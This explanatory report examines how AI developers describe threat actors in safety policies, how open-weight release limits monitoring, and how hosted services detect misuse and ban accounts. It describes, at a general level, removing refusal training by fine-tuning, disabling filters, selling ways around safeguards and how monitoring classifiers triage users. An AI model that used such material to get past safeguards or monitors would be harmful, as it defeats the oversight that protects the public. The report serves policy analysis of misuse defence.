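# What AI Developers Disclose About Threat Actors Under Open and Closed Release

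## Two kinds of disclosure, and what open release changes

Companies that build large AI models publish two kinds of information about the people who might misuse them. Before a release, a developer may publish an adversary profile, which describes the skill, money, equipment and time available to the people it is guarding against. After a release, it may publish a threat report, which describes misuse it has found, usually as a series of case studies.

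Two invented examples show the difference. In a profile, a developer might write that it tests whether its model would help someone with a chemistry degree make a toxic agent while working alone for six months with a budget of $20,000. In a threat report, the same developer might write that in March it closed 14 accounts that a fraud ring had used to write messages to customers of a Spanish bank. It might add that it has moderate confidence that the ring had attacked two other banks before.

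The chemist is imaginary, so the developer needs no data about real users to describe one. It could find the fraud ring only because it could see the accounts and what their owners typed. A developer can therefore write a profile for any model, but it can write a threat report only about use that it, or someone who tells it, can observe. When a developer publishes a model's weights (its trained numerical parameters), it loses most of its ability to observe how the model is used.

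Cybersecurity has long relied on backward-looking knowledge. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' goals and techniques, draws on incidents defenders have already seen. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that such catalogues are better suited to investigating an attack than to deciding on a model's release, because the release decision concerns people who have not acted yet.

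### Threat actors and the terms for describing them

In this report, a threat actor, or adversary, is a person, group or state that tries to cause harm by misusing an AI model. The usual classes, ordered roughly by increasing skill and resources, start with novices, who lack training in the field where they would do harm. Lone criminals have some skill and a motive, but only their own money and equipment. Organised crime has staff, infrastructure and income. Expert teams could do much of the harmful work without a model. States can add laboratories, intelligence services and the ability to sustain a project for years.

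These boundaries are conventions that vary with each scheme's purpose. Zhang describes a scheme from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, that sorts hackers who might steal model weights into five tiers. The second tier is a single proficient person with a few weeks, up to $10,000 and personal equipment; the top tier is a priority operation by one of the world's most capable cyber institutions. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, instead sorts people by what they can do to downloaded weights. Ordinary users depend on ready-made bypass tools, skilled developers can modify a model on one machine, professional teams can retrain it fully, and well-resourced actors rival the developer's own staff. A virologist in a state weapons programme might be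 an expert under one scheme and an ordinary user under the other. Zhang proposes replacing the single label with six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the domain, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

Threat reports use two more terms. Attribution is a judgment about who is behind an operation, stated with a degree of confidence. An indicator of compromise is a technical trace, such as a web domain or the fingerprint of a malicious file, that other defenders can use to recognise the same attack.

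Uplift is how much more harm an actor can do with the model than without it. Researchers estimate it by giving one group of people the model and a similar group only ordinary tools. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial in which novices with several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with internet search. This result depends on the participants as well as the models, since an expert team might have gained far less.

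Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing tools and models make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed it as the right measure for open releases, with closed models and web search among the baselines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, points out a weakness in this measure, which is that each release can add only a little risk to the one before while the total rises substantially.

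### From internal use to downloadable weights

"Open" and "closed" are shorthand for a range of ways to release a model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) divides this range into six levels, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses seven. The most closed models are those a company keeps to itself, as Google did with Flamingo. Hosted models are also closed. The company runs them on computers it controls, and users reach them through an app or through a programming interface (API) that lets their own software send requests. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it further on their own examples, while the weights stay private.

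An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. People often call these models open source, though most of their developers don't publish the training data and code. The most open releases include both.

A company can also vary who gets access at a given level. In June 2026 Anthropic, a US developer of closed models, offered Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. It kept this split for the next version in September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). A company can also stage access over time, starting with vetted users or a hosted service and releasing the weights later, if at all. Tse and colleagues describe Z.ai's staged release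 of GLM-5.3 in 2026. Security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then broadened access and offered an API, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

Zhang places the critical boundary at the point where weights become public. A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back. Intermediate arrangements near that boundary have been hard to maintain. In 2022, Stability AI hosted its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to release the weights later, but Solaiman recounts that they leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

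### Five properties of open weights

Kapoor and colleagues list five ways open-weight models differ from closed ones. Each affects what a developer can know about its adversaries.

Open release broadens access, since a developer can set conditions on who may download the weights but can hardly enforce them. Cost and lack of skill still keep people out. Meta's Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, runs at home on two high-end Apple desktop computers, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Few novices own such computers, but they can rent the model from one of the many companies that host it.

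Users can also customise an open-weight model far more freely. They can fine-tune it, shrink it to run on smaller machines, or use it for distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. A modified copy that someone other than the developer publishes or runs is called a derivative model. Many of these changes are benign, such as adapting a model to a language that large companies neglect. But the same methods can remove a model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, and filters outside the model are even easier to defeat. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper and colleagues (2026) leave output filters out of their list of distinctive open-weight safeguards because anyone running the model can trivially disable them. Customisation also blurs the distinctions between classes of threat actor. As Tse and colleagues note, a professional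 team can strip a model's safeguards once and republish it, so that an ordinary user only has to download it.

The third property is local use. A hospital or bank can run an open-weight model on its own hardware without sending confidential records to anyone. Many individuals want this too. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online forum for people who run models themselves, found users who valued control over their data, sought the freedom to bypass safeguards, and objected to developers' paternalism. Local use makes the policy question harder than security concerns alone suggest, because it protects patients' records as well as hiding fraud rings from the developer.

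A developer also cannot recall released weights. It can stop distributing them and ask sharing sites to do the same, which will deter casual users. But existing copies will keep working, and the people who have them can pass them on.

The last property is the inability to monitor or moderate use, which Kapoor and colleagues qualify. People run open-weight models on their own machines, on rented general-purpose cloud computers, and on dedicated model-hosting platforms. By default, the developer sees none of this use. But the operator of a dedicated platform knows which models it is running, and the developer may be able to arrange some monitoring with it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes some misuse of open-weight models as impossible to monitor, which fits local use much better than use through a host.

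This blind spot affects what can be inferred from a lack of reported misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns against treating the lack of widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models so far as evidence that they are safe. That seems a little too strong for visible catastrophes, since people would notice one even if no developer was watching. The warning holds for fraud, harassment or quiet research into weapons, because a developer that can't see local use would have nothing to report even if such misuse were occurring.

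### What a developer can do after release

The practical differences come down to four powers, and each depends on who is running the model.

| Power | Closed model on the developer's own service | Open-weight model on another company's service | Open-weight model on the user's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| See prompts and outputs | Yes, within its data-retention rules | The host may; the developer only by agreement | No |
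| Ban accounts | Yes, though people can return under new names | The host can | There is no account to ban |
| Update filters | Yes, for everyone at once | The host decides | The user can ignore or delete them |
| Withdraw the model | Yes | The host can stop offering it | No |

Even the first column has limits. Tse and colleagues note that providers of closed models see little of what customers eventually do with the outputs, and that customers with fine-tuning access have also overridden safeguards on hosted models. A developer must also choose to keep the logs. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards, and it acknowledged that it lost goodwill with customers as a result.

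Two episodes show how open and closed release differ when someone wants a model withdrawn. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm, and the company announced the same day that it was removing both models for every customer, though it disputed the government's reasons. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

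The other episode concerns Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. In autumn 2025 US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had fabricated news stories about her. VentureBeat reported that Google removed the model from AI Studio, its hosted tool for developers, but kept it available through an API. In *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), the senator's office objected that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications. The office was a party to the dispute, but its technical point is sound, since removing a model from a website doesn't delete copies people have already downloaded. *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026) reports that Gemma passed one billion downloads in August 2026. Downloads overstate the number of users, because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly, but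 any plausible correction would still leave many copies outside Google's control.

### Open and closed models from the same company

The terms "open" and "closed" apply to individual models, since one company can release both kinds. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019, while its release list for 2026 shows GPT-6 models arriving in ChatGPT and the API. Google builds its open-weight Gemma models from the same technology as its hosted Gemini models, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma* page. Meta became known in the field for its open-weight Llama models, but in April 2026 it launched the first Muse Spark as a proprietary model, mainly for its own products (Fortune, 2026). That October, Meta released the closed models Wonder and Wonder Full on a Monday and Muse Spark Open that Thursday, according to AFP's *Meta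 Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026).

Most open-weight developers also run hosted services. Z.ai sells access to GLM models through an API, and DeepSeek and Alibaba offer both apps and APIs. These developers have records of the people who use their services, so open release alone cannot explain why one of them publishes no threat reports. When OpenAI or Google finds misuse in its own logs, those logs cover only its hosted services, not what people do with copies of gpt-oss or Gemma that they run themselves.

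### Six kinds of evidence

Evidence about threat actors comes from six kinds of source, and each suits a different question.

- Policy documents are chiefly frontier safety policies, the published plans in which developers commit to testing models for severe risks and adding safeguards at set thresholds. Whom does a developer say it is guarding against, and how precisely?
- Usage records are the logs of prompts, outputs and account data that the operator of a hosted service can inspect. How much misuse does the operator detect, and how many accounts does it close?
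- Case reports are the individual investigations that make up a threat report. What did particular actors do with a model, and who were they?
- Traces in the wild include derivative models on sharing sites and malicious software that calls an open-weight model. What misuse can outsiders find where no developer has logs?
- Pre-release experiments put a model, often with its safeguards deliberately removed, through dangerous tasks. What could an actor with given skills and resources do with the weights?
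- Outside assessments and legally required reports come from people other than the developer, or from the developer under legal duty. Does a company do and disclose what it has promised?

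## Which adversaries developers name in their safety policies

The thresholds in frontier safety policies often depend on who is using the model. One of Anthropic's, for instance, is met when a model could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons. A model could meet that threshold and still give little help to an expert such as a professor of toxicology.

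Zhang surveyed the twelve developers that had published such policies by 21 April 2026, working from a list kept by METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The survey covers two kinds of harm: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and offensive cyber operations, meaning attacks on computer systems. For each, Zhang copied out every passage that describes a threat actor. Eight developers describe one for CBRN and seven for cyber, the difference being Anthropic. Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia and xAI describe nobody in either domain. In shortened form, the entries are:

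| Developer | CBRN weapons | Offensive cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | A moderately skilled actor, such as someone with undergraduate-level knowledge of cyber operations |
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds; small teams; expert-backed teams with moderate resources; well-resourced actors | None |
| Cohere | None | None |
| G42 | Someone with only introductory biology experience; a "determined actor" | A "determined actor" |
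| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Well-resourced state actors |
| Magic | A malicious non-expert or expert | A malicious expert; a talented undergraduate with three months and $1 million of compute |
| Meta | Small cells with low or moderate skill; well-resourced groups with high skill | Expert teams, as a yardstick for work that would take them a month or more |
| Microsoft | People with a science or technical education; experts with doctorates | Low-skilled and low-to-medium-skilled actors; well-resourced experts |
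| NAVER | None | None |
| Nvidia | None | None |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant technical background; experts; non-state actors; terrorists | "Unilateral actors"; professional hackers |
| xAI | None | None |

The count of seven for cyber is generous because it includes two borderline entries. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, is counted for a list of techniques and the phrase "even a determined actor". Meta's entry is more about how hard a task is than about who the attacker is. The CBRN column is narrower than its heading suggests, since most of the descriptions concern chemical and biological weapons.

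A developer marked "None" may still have adversaries in mind, as xAI did. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a 2025 version of xAI's policy in which the company warns that unprotected models could help "bad actors" develop CBRN or cyber weapons. xAI did not distinguish between, for example, a lone amateur and a government laboratory.

### How the choice of adversary changes a test

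Developers use similar terms for adversaries with different levels of skill. Someone with a biology degree would probably count as a novice under OpenAI's policy and as medium-skilled under Microsoft's. If both companies said that their models gave novices little help, their claims would cover different groups of people.

Magic, a US company that builds coding models, comes closest to fully profiling an adversary. Its cyber threshold concerns a talented computer science undergraduate who, with three months and $1 million to spend on computing, would have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. An evaluator could build a test from this profile, for example by recruiting undergraduates, giving them the model and the money, and checking after three months whether any had taken over a replica of a water company's control network.

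"Well-resourced" is a much less specific description for an evaluator to use. One evaluator might picture five criminals with $50,000 who want to be paid within a week, and another a ministry with $10 million and no deadline. This choice can decide the result because it affects how many attempts the evaluator allows. Suppose a model writes a working attack on 2% of its attempts, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.98^k, which is about 10% for five attempts and 87% for a hundred. An evaluator who allows five attempts might call the model safe, while one who allows a hundred would not. Zhang raises this choice between five attempts and a hundred, and points out that a policy with a vague adversary can't determine which to use.

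The number of attempts probably matters more for cyberattacks than for biology. A hacker usually learns at once whether an attack worked and can discard the failures, while someone with a hundred suggested laboratory protocols has to try them, which takes materials and weeks of work. On the cyber side, Zhang cites work by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which found that models succeeded more often at cyber tasks when testers let them process more text. Tests with tighter limits on text had therefore underestimated what a well-funded attacker could do.

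Several developers say they want their tests to be realistic. Meta aims to model competent adversaries and to account for their money, computing power and access to laboratories. OpenAI tries to approximate the high end of the effort that threat actors would put into getting dangerous help from a model. Zhang objects that nobody can check whether a test is realistic without knowing which actor it is supposed to resemble, because a test that is realistic for criminals is unrealistic for a government ministry.

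This seems right, but a specific profile also has a drawback. If the undergraduate in Magic's profile fails, ten undergraduates with the same budget might still succeed, as might one with a friend who works at the water company. A developer that publishes only one specific profile could assess that adversary well and still learn little about others.

### Policies revised since the survey

Anthropic has repeatedly changed its description of the more capable CBRN adversary. In March 2025, according to the change log on its website (Anthropic, 2026), it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. Zhang recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic admitted it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could give such help. By the April version that Zhang surveyed, the example adversary had become a moderately resourced team with expert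 backing. Anthropic revised the threshold again in May.

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) refers to a "well-resourced team" and now explains the label in a footnote. The team might have millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top programmes. A model crosses the threshold if it would let this team design and deploy a new chemical or biological weapon that would otherwise require one of a small number (perhaps hundreds) of world-leading specialists. Anthropic suggests using a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for "otherwise". These details are much more useful than the label alone, though Anthropic still doesn't specify the team's size, equipment or time.

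A policy can also name an adversary without promising to stop it. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends safeguards that even well-resourced and well-staffed actors are unlikely to get around reliably, but says it cannot commit to following its recommendations unilaterally. For its own models, it promises protections at least as strong as its existing ones, applied to more kinds of use.

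A developer can also name people it is not guarding against. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from the scope of one of its security standards. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added security measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state actors in April 2026, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update. Google DeepMind published the updated *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on 17 April, four days before the cut-off for Zhang's survey, but the survey used the previous version.

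Anthropic's silence on cyber attackers is harder to explain, because the company held back its Mythos model from general release over cybersecurity concerns. Its July policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. Anthropic covers cyber offence in a separate framework written to comply with Californian law, but Zhang searched that document too and found no description of a threat actor.

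On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet Californian and European requirements, but kept its 2025 Preparedness Framework as the foundation. It was still using the Preparedness Framework in August, when it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming Astra model. The entries that Zhang took from the Preparedness Framework were therefore still current.

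### RAND's five tiers and Zhang's six attributes

RAND's five tiers of weight thieves, which date from 2024, are in full:

1. Amateurs.
2. Skilled professionals who take an opportunity when they see one.
3. Criminal hacking groups, and insiders at the company that holds the weights.
4. The world's leading cyber institutions, on routine operations.
5. The best of those institutions, on an operation that matters most to them.

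Google DeepMind argues that the people who would gain most from a model's help with CBRN weapons have low to medium resources, and so are unlikely to be able to steal weights protected at RAND's third security tier. This argument is sensible for a closed model, because the most likely weapon-makers would have to use the hosted service, where the company can see them. It doesn't apply once a developer publishes the weights, because nobody then has to steal them.

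RAND considered headcount, knowledge, infrastructure, money and time in describing each tier, but a single ladder works best for attackers who have more of everything as they go up. Real ones can be uneven. A small cell of extremists might have little money or equipment but plenty of expertise and patience. Zhang therefore scores each attribute separately:

| Attribute | What it measures | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
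|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Skill with AI models | Prompts a model through an existing app | Makes breakthroughs in what models can do |
| Prior domain knowledge | Expertise in the harmful field, without AI | No relevant knowledge | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisational capacity | People and how they work together | One to four people doing everything | An institution of 100 or more |
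| Operational infrastructure | Equipment and access already in hand | Whatever the public can get | Large facilities built for the purpose |
| Financial capacity | Money to buy more | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Duration, including preparation | Under a day | Over six months |

All of these measure capacity. Motive is absent, so a blackmailer and a religious extremist with the same means would get the same score.

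For the money tiers, Zhang looked at what past attackers had spent. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. In 2026 dollars, the September 11 attacks cost roughly $900,000, and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo spent roughly $69 million on its sarin nerve agent programme. These figures help rule out implausible assumptions, but cheap conventional plots are a weak guide to what an AI-assisted biological attack would cost.

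The time tiers have a similar problem. In 272 US terrorism cases with usable dates, a quarter of the attackers planned for 20 days or less and a quarter for 286 days or more. For hackers, Zhang used figures from the security company Mandiant, which found that intruders in 2025 spent a median of 14 days inside a network before being detected. As Zhang acknowledges, the first dataset covers preparation before an attack and the second covers what happens after a break-in. The 14 days therefore leave out any time a hacker spent preparing, which might have been months.

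Zhang's worked CBRN example is a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology who works alone in a shared university laboratory for one to six months, with less than $1,000 to spend. This person already knows much of what a chatbot could teach them about microbes, so an evaluator should test whether the model helps with planning and logistics rather than rely on a quiz about hazardous biology. The evaluator should also recruit participants with doctorates, because second-year undergraduates would struggle with steps that this researcher finds easy.

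Even in this case, the scoring is inconsistent. Zhang describes the researcher as having little experience of AI beyond consumer apps, which fits the lowest tier of technical sophistication, but assigns the second tier, which is for people who run their own models. The difference matters because someone in the lowest tier has to use a company's service, where the company could notice their questions, while someone in the second tier can work unobserved on their own machine.

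Five of the attributes have five tiers and infrastructure has four, which gives 5⁵ × 4 = 12,500 possible profiles, too many for any developer to test. Zhang allows ranges, such as any time horizon up to a month, which reduces the number considerably. Under the proposal, developers would publish the profiles that concern them in their safety policies, then explain in each model's documentation how their tests matched those profiles. Outside auditors would check both. The approach borrows from medicine and economics, where researchers register a study's design before they know the results.

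Zhang argues that developers can share a scheme even if they worry about different threats, because a common vocabulary makes their disagreements visible without requiring them to agree. I think the more serious objection is that a developer could choose adversaries that were sure to fail against its model. Publishing the profile wouldn't prevent this, but outsiders could at least see that the developer had chosen weak adversaries.

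### Why open-weight developers are missing

Zhang concludes that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely not disclosed adversaries. The survey only weakly supports this because it covered frontier safety policies, so a company without one could not appear in the table. It would have missed any adversary described in a DeepSeek technical report or in the documentation for a model from Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax or Mistral.

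Among the twelve developers, release mode explains little about which ones describe adversaries. OpenAI, Google and Meta all publish weights for some of their models and describe actors in both domains, while Cohere and xAI mainly sell access to hosted models and describe none. Country isn't a clear predictor either, since Nvidia and xAI are American and name no actors, while G42 is Emirati and names some. None of the twelve is from China or the European Union, so the survey can't show what difference nationality makes there. As a rough comparison, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the US nonprofit Future of Life Institute, gave failing grades to xAI from the US, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from the EU. Those grades cover far more than adversary profiles, but they are evidence against the idea that poor safety practice is peculiar to one country.

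The lack of a policy is the most direct explanation. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list, names six companies that signed safety commitments connected with the 2024 AI summit in Seoul but had not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai). This explains why MiniMax is missing from Zhang's table. The four blank rows show that a developer can also have a policy without naming any adversaries in it.

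It also doesn't explain why these companies had no policy. Openness may be part of the reason. A typical policy promises filters, identity checks and bans for misuse, and a developer that gives its weights away can't enforce any of these on people who run the model themselves, so it may have less reason to write a policy. This is a guess, and it would be hard to test with a dozen companies, because so many of the most prominent open-weight developers are Chinese that the effect of openness is hard to separate from that of nationality.

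### Z.ai's four types of actor

Z.ai is the best evidence against a simple version of either explanation. It is Chinese and publishes weights, but later in 2026, after Zhang's cut-off, it and Concordia AI published the framework by Tse and colleagues, which lists four types of actor. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the Chinese research institute Shanghai AI Lab, had already treated "threat source" as one of three dimensions of risk, alongside a model's capabilities and the setting in which people use it. That approach came from an earlier framework that the lab had written with Concordia AI.

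The two organisations later produced a second version of their framework. Much of its advice for risky models relied on checking users' identities, restricting what passes through an API and overseeing deployment. Tse and colleagues rewrote that advice for developers who cannot do these things.

Tse and colleagues judge skill differently from Zhang. Zhang puts people who can fine-tune a model's weights in the fourth of five tiers of technical sophistication. Tse and colleagues put someone who does this on a single machine, with publicly available tools, in the second of their four types of actor. A developer that followed Zhang might treat such people as rare specialists, while one that followed Tse and colleagues would expect to meet them quite often.

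The four types also affect where a developer should set its thresholds. A company that hosts a model can give access to a vetted vaccine laboratory and refuse a stranger, but publishing the weights gives all four types access. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to measure the most dangerous capability that a well-resourced actor could draw out by fine-tuning, and to set lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones. They would weigh this against society's ability to absorb the harm, and they allow that thresholds might rise over time if the open-weight community proved good at spotting threats. They don't quantify how much lower the thresholds should start.

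They offer all this as guidance for the open-weight community, which is weaker than a promise about how Z.ai will test its own models. The types cover skill with AI, computing power and, at the top level, money and data, but omit knowledge of biology, access to a laboratory and how many months someone is willing to spend. The omission matters because the need for AI skill is probably the least reliable barrier to misusing an open-weight model. Once a professional team has republished a version that no longer refuses, Zhang's microbiologist doesn't need to know how to remove the safeguards. Whether the attack succeeds then depends much more on the laboratory, money and training in microbiology, so a developer deciding whether to publish weights would need a profile that includes them.

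## Usage records: monitoring hosted models and counting banned accounts

A company that hosts a model can compare the adversaries it expected with the ones who actually use the model. Almost everything in its logs is harmless, and the logs are far too large for anyone to read in full, so most of the work of finding misuse is deciding which records to review.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page divides that work into six steps. Staff detect suspicious activity, investigate what the user was doing, attribute it to someone where the evidence allows, disrupt it by banning the accounts, strengthen the company's safeguards, and share what they learned with governments, partners or the public. OpenAI and Google take much the same steps but describe them less formally.

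### From a flagged prompt to a closed account

Detection usually starts with classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories such as "likely malware" and "harmless". According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company builds its classifiers from Claude, and each one checks for a particular kind of violation during a conversation. When a classifier flags a likely attempt to produce malware or spam, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's reply. In a narrow set of cases, it can stop Claude from replying. The classifiers must process trillions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), so they need to use little computing power.

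OpenAI also narrows the data with inexpensive tools before using more expensive ones, according to *Building the Future of AI*, a 2026 talk by Tobias Peyerl, OpenAI's head of strategic intelligence. Inexpensive classifiers search very large datasets, helped by embeddings, which represent texts as numbers so that software can find passages with similar meanings. Other tools group the results into patterns. More expensive reasoning models then grade them, and AI agents may draft a report overnight for an investigator to check in the morning. Peyerl would probably want a person involved in any case that might go to the police, but he thinks OpenAI can automate much more of its work on scams.

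Some misuse doesn't show up in a single conversation. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user might be testing the site, or might be running a click farm that cheats advertisers. To catch such cases, Anthropic uses hierarchical summarisation, in which a model first summarises each interaction and then analyses the summaries together for signs of misuse across the account. A separate tool groups conversations into broad topics, so staff can study how people use Claude without reading individual chats.

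Reading conversations together can also clear innocent users. Anthropic's classifier for nuclear weapons flagged some exchanges about current events. Anthropic found that hierarchical summarisation correctly identified these as harmless because it used more context.

Other leads come from outside the logs. Anthropic takes tips from intelligence partners, follows hacker forums and compares industry reports with its own records. By May 2025, it was also paying outside firms to watch black markets for leaked passwords and new ways around its safeguards. Peyerl gives the example of an investigator who notices oddly punctuated posts on social media and then checks whether someone is using OpenAI's models to mass-produce them.

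Google has an unusual advantage because its Mandiant unit helps organisations that hackers have broken into. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on that work as well as on activity in Gemini, so Google can sometimes find attackers who use another company's model. In one case, the group's analysts concluded from an attack's code that criminals had written it with AI, though probably not with Gemini.

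A person then has to work out what the flagged user was doing. According to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI's trained reviewers look at the conversation, what came before and after it, and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, escalate it or ban the user. If they find an imminent and credible risk of harm to other people, OpenAI tells the police.

Identifying who is behind an account is often harder than deciding to ban it, and a company can close an account without knowing who owns it. In early 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil Claude. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* quotes the evidence Anthropic cited: matching IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from industry partners. Most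 of this evidence doesn't come from the text of the prompts, so a user who words every request carefully may still be traceable.

When OpenAI bans an account, it also bans the user's other accounts and tries to stop the user from opening new ones, because closing one account may achieve little. Google disables accounts and other assets, then uses what it learns to change its classifiers and sometimes the model itself. Anthropic updates its classifiers, its policies and the safeguards in its products.

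### Why a good detector still needs investigators

Misuse is rare compared with ordinary use, so even an accurate detector is unreliable on its own. Suppose, using invented numbers, a service has 10 million accounts and 100 of them are malicious. A detector catches 90% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest.

- True alarms: 0.9 × 100 = 90
- False alarms: 0.001 × 9,999,900 ≈ 10,000

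Fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts is malicious, so if the company banned them all automatically, it would ban about 111 innocent users for each malicious one.

A second, slower and more expensive check might keep 90% of the malicious accounts in this pile but only 1% of the innocent ones. That would leave 81 malicious accounts and about 100 innocent ones, which a small team could read. But the two checks together would have missed 19 of the original 100 malicious accounts. The calculation also assumes that the checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic, since both might flag a novelist who writes convincing ransom notes. Peyerl put great weight on the quality of the grading models because they largely determine how many innocent accounts reach the investigators.

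A company can decide how many false alarms to accept for each kind of harm. It might accept thousands to catch one person making a nerve agent, but far fewer to catch someone writing spam.

### What the ban totals count

Anthropic publishes enforcement totals every six months. The newest figures come from Anthropic (2026). The older ones come from its edition for late 2025 and two earlier editions, Anthropic (2025) and Anthropic (2025). The last column is calculated from the others.

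| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, but misuse may not have risen with them. Anthropic does not break bans down by reason, and it can ban an account for breaking its commercial terms or using Claude in an unsupported country, as well as for trying to hurt someone. Its explanation of the figures mentioned only Usage Policy violations until the first half of 2025, while later editions add violations of the terms of service and the rules on supported regions. More users, better detection or a campaign against fake accounts could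 each explain some of the rise.

The appeals are slightly more informative. Anthropic reversed at least 42,000 bans in six months, and the success rate of appeals roughly tripled, so as the pace of banning rose, a larger share of bans probably fell on people who had done nothing wrong. The true error rate remains unknown because only about 3.5% of banned users appealed. Those who didn't may include innocent users who switched to another chatbot as well as fraudsters who had spare accounts and little reason to appeal.

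Anthropic does break down the reports of child sexual abuse material it sends to the US clearing house. Of 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from matching uploaded files against digital fingerprints of known images. That method works well because the same images circulate repeatedly. A new phishing message or piece of malware may match nothing in a database, so investigators depend much more on classifiers and judgment.

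Other counts use different units. Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues (2025) reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, but a network could be a handful of accounts or several hundred. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* page lists the company's detection methods and penalties without totals. In September 2026 Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity and found about 35 research efforts that might support biological weapons, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. The fixed period brings this figure closer to a rate and makes it easier to interpret than a list of cases, but it covers only what Anthropic noticed, and the company could not tell whether anyone intended harm.

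### The study of 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes what malicious users do much more fully. It analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers selected these from a larger number of such accounts because their records contained enough detail to identify the users' methods.

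They matched the methods described in a summary of each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. A tactic is something an attacker wants to achieve at one stage of an attack, such as getting into a network. A technique is a way of achieving it, such as sending a deceptive email, and many techniques have more specific sub-techniques. The 832 accounts produced 13,873 observations, which covered all 14 tactics and 482 different techniques and sub-techniques. The median account used 16 of these techniques and sub-techniques.

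| What the users did with AI | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Wrote malware | 67.3% |
| Disguised files or code | 64.7% |
| Collected data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Interfered with security software | 54.9% |
| Moved from one computer to others inside a compromised network | 6.5% |

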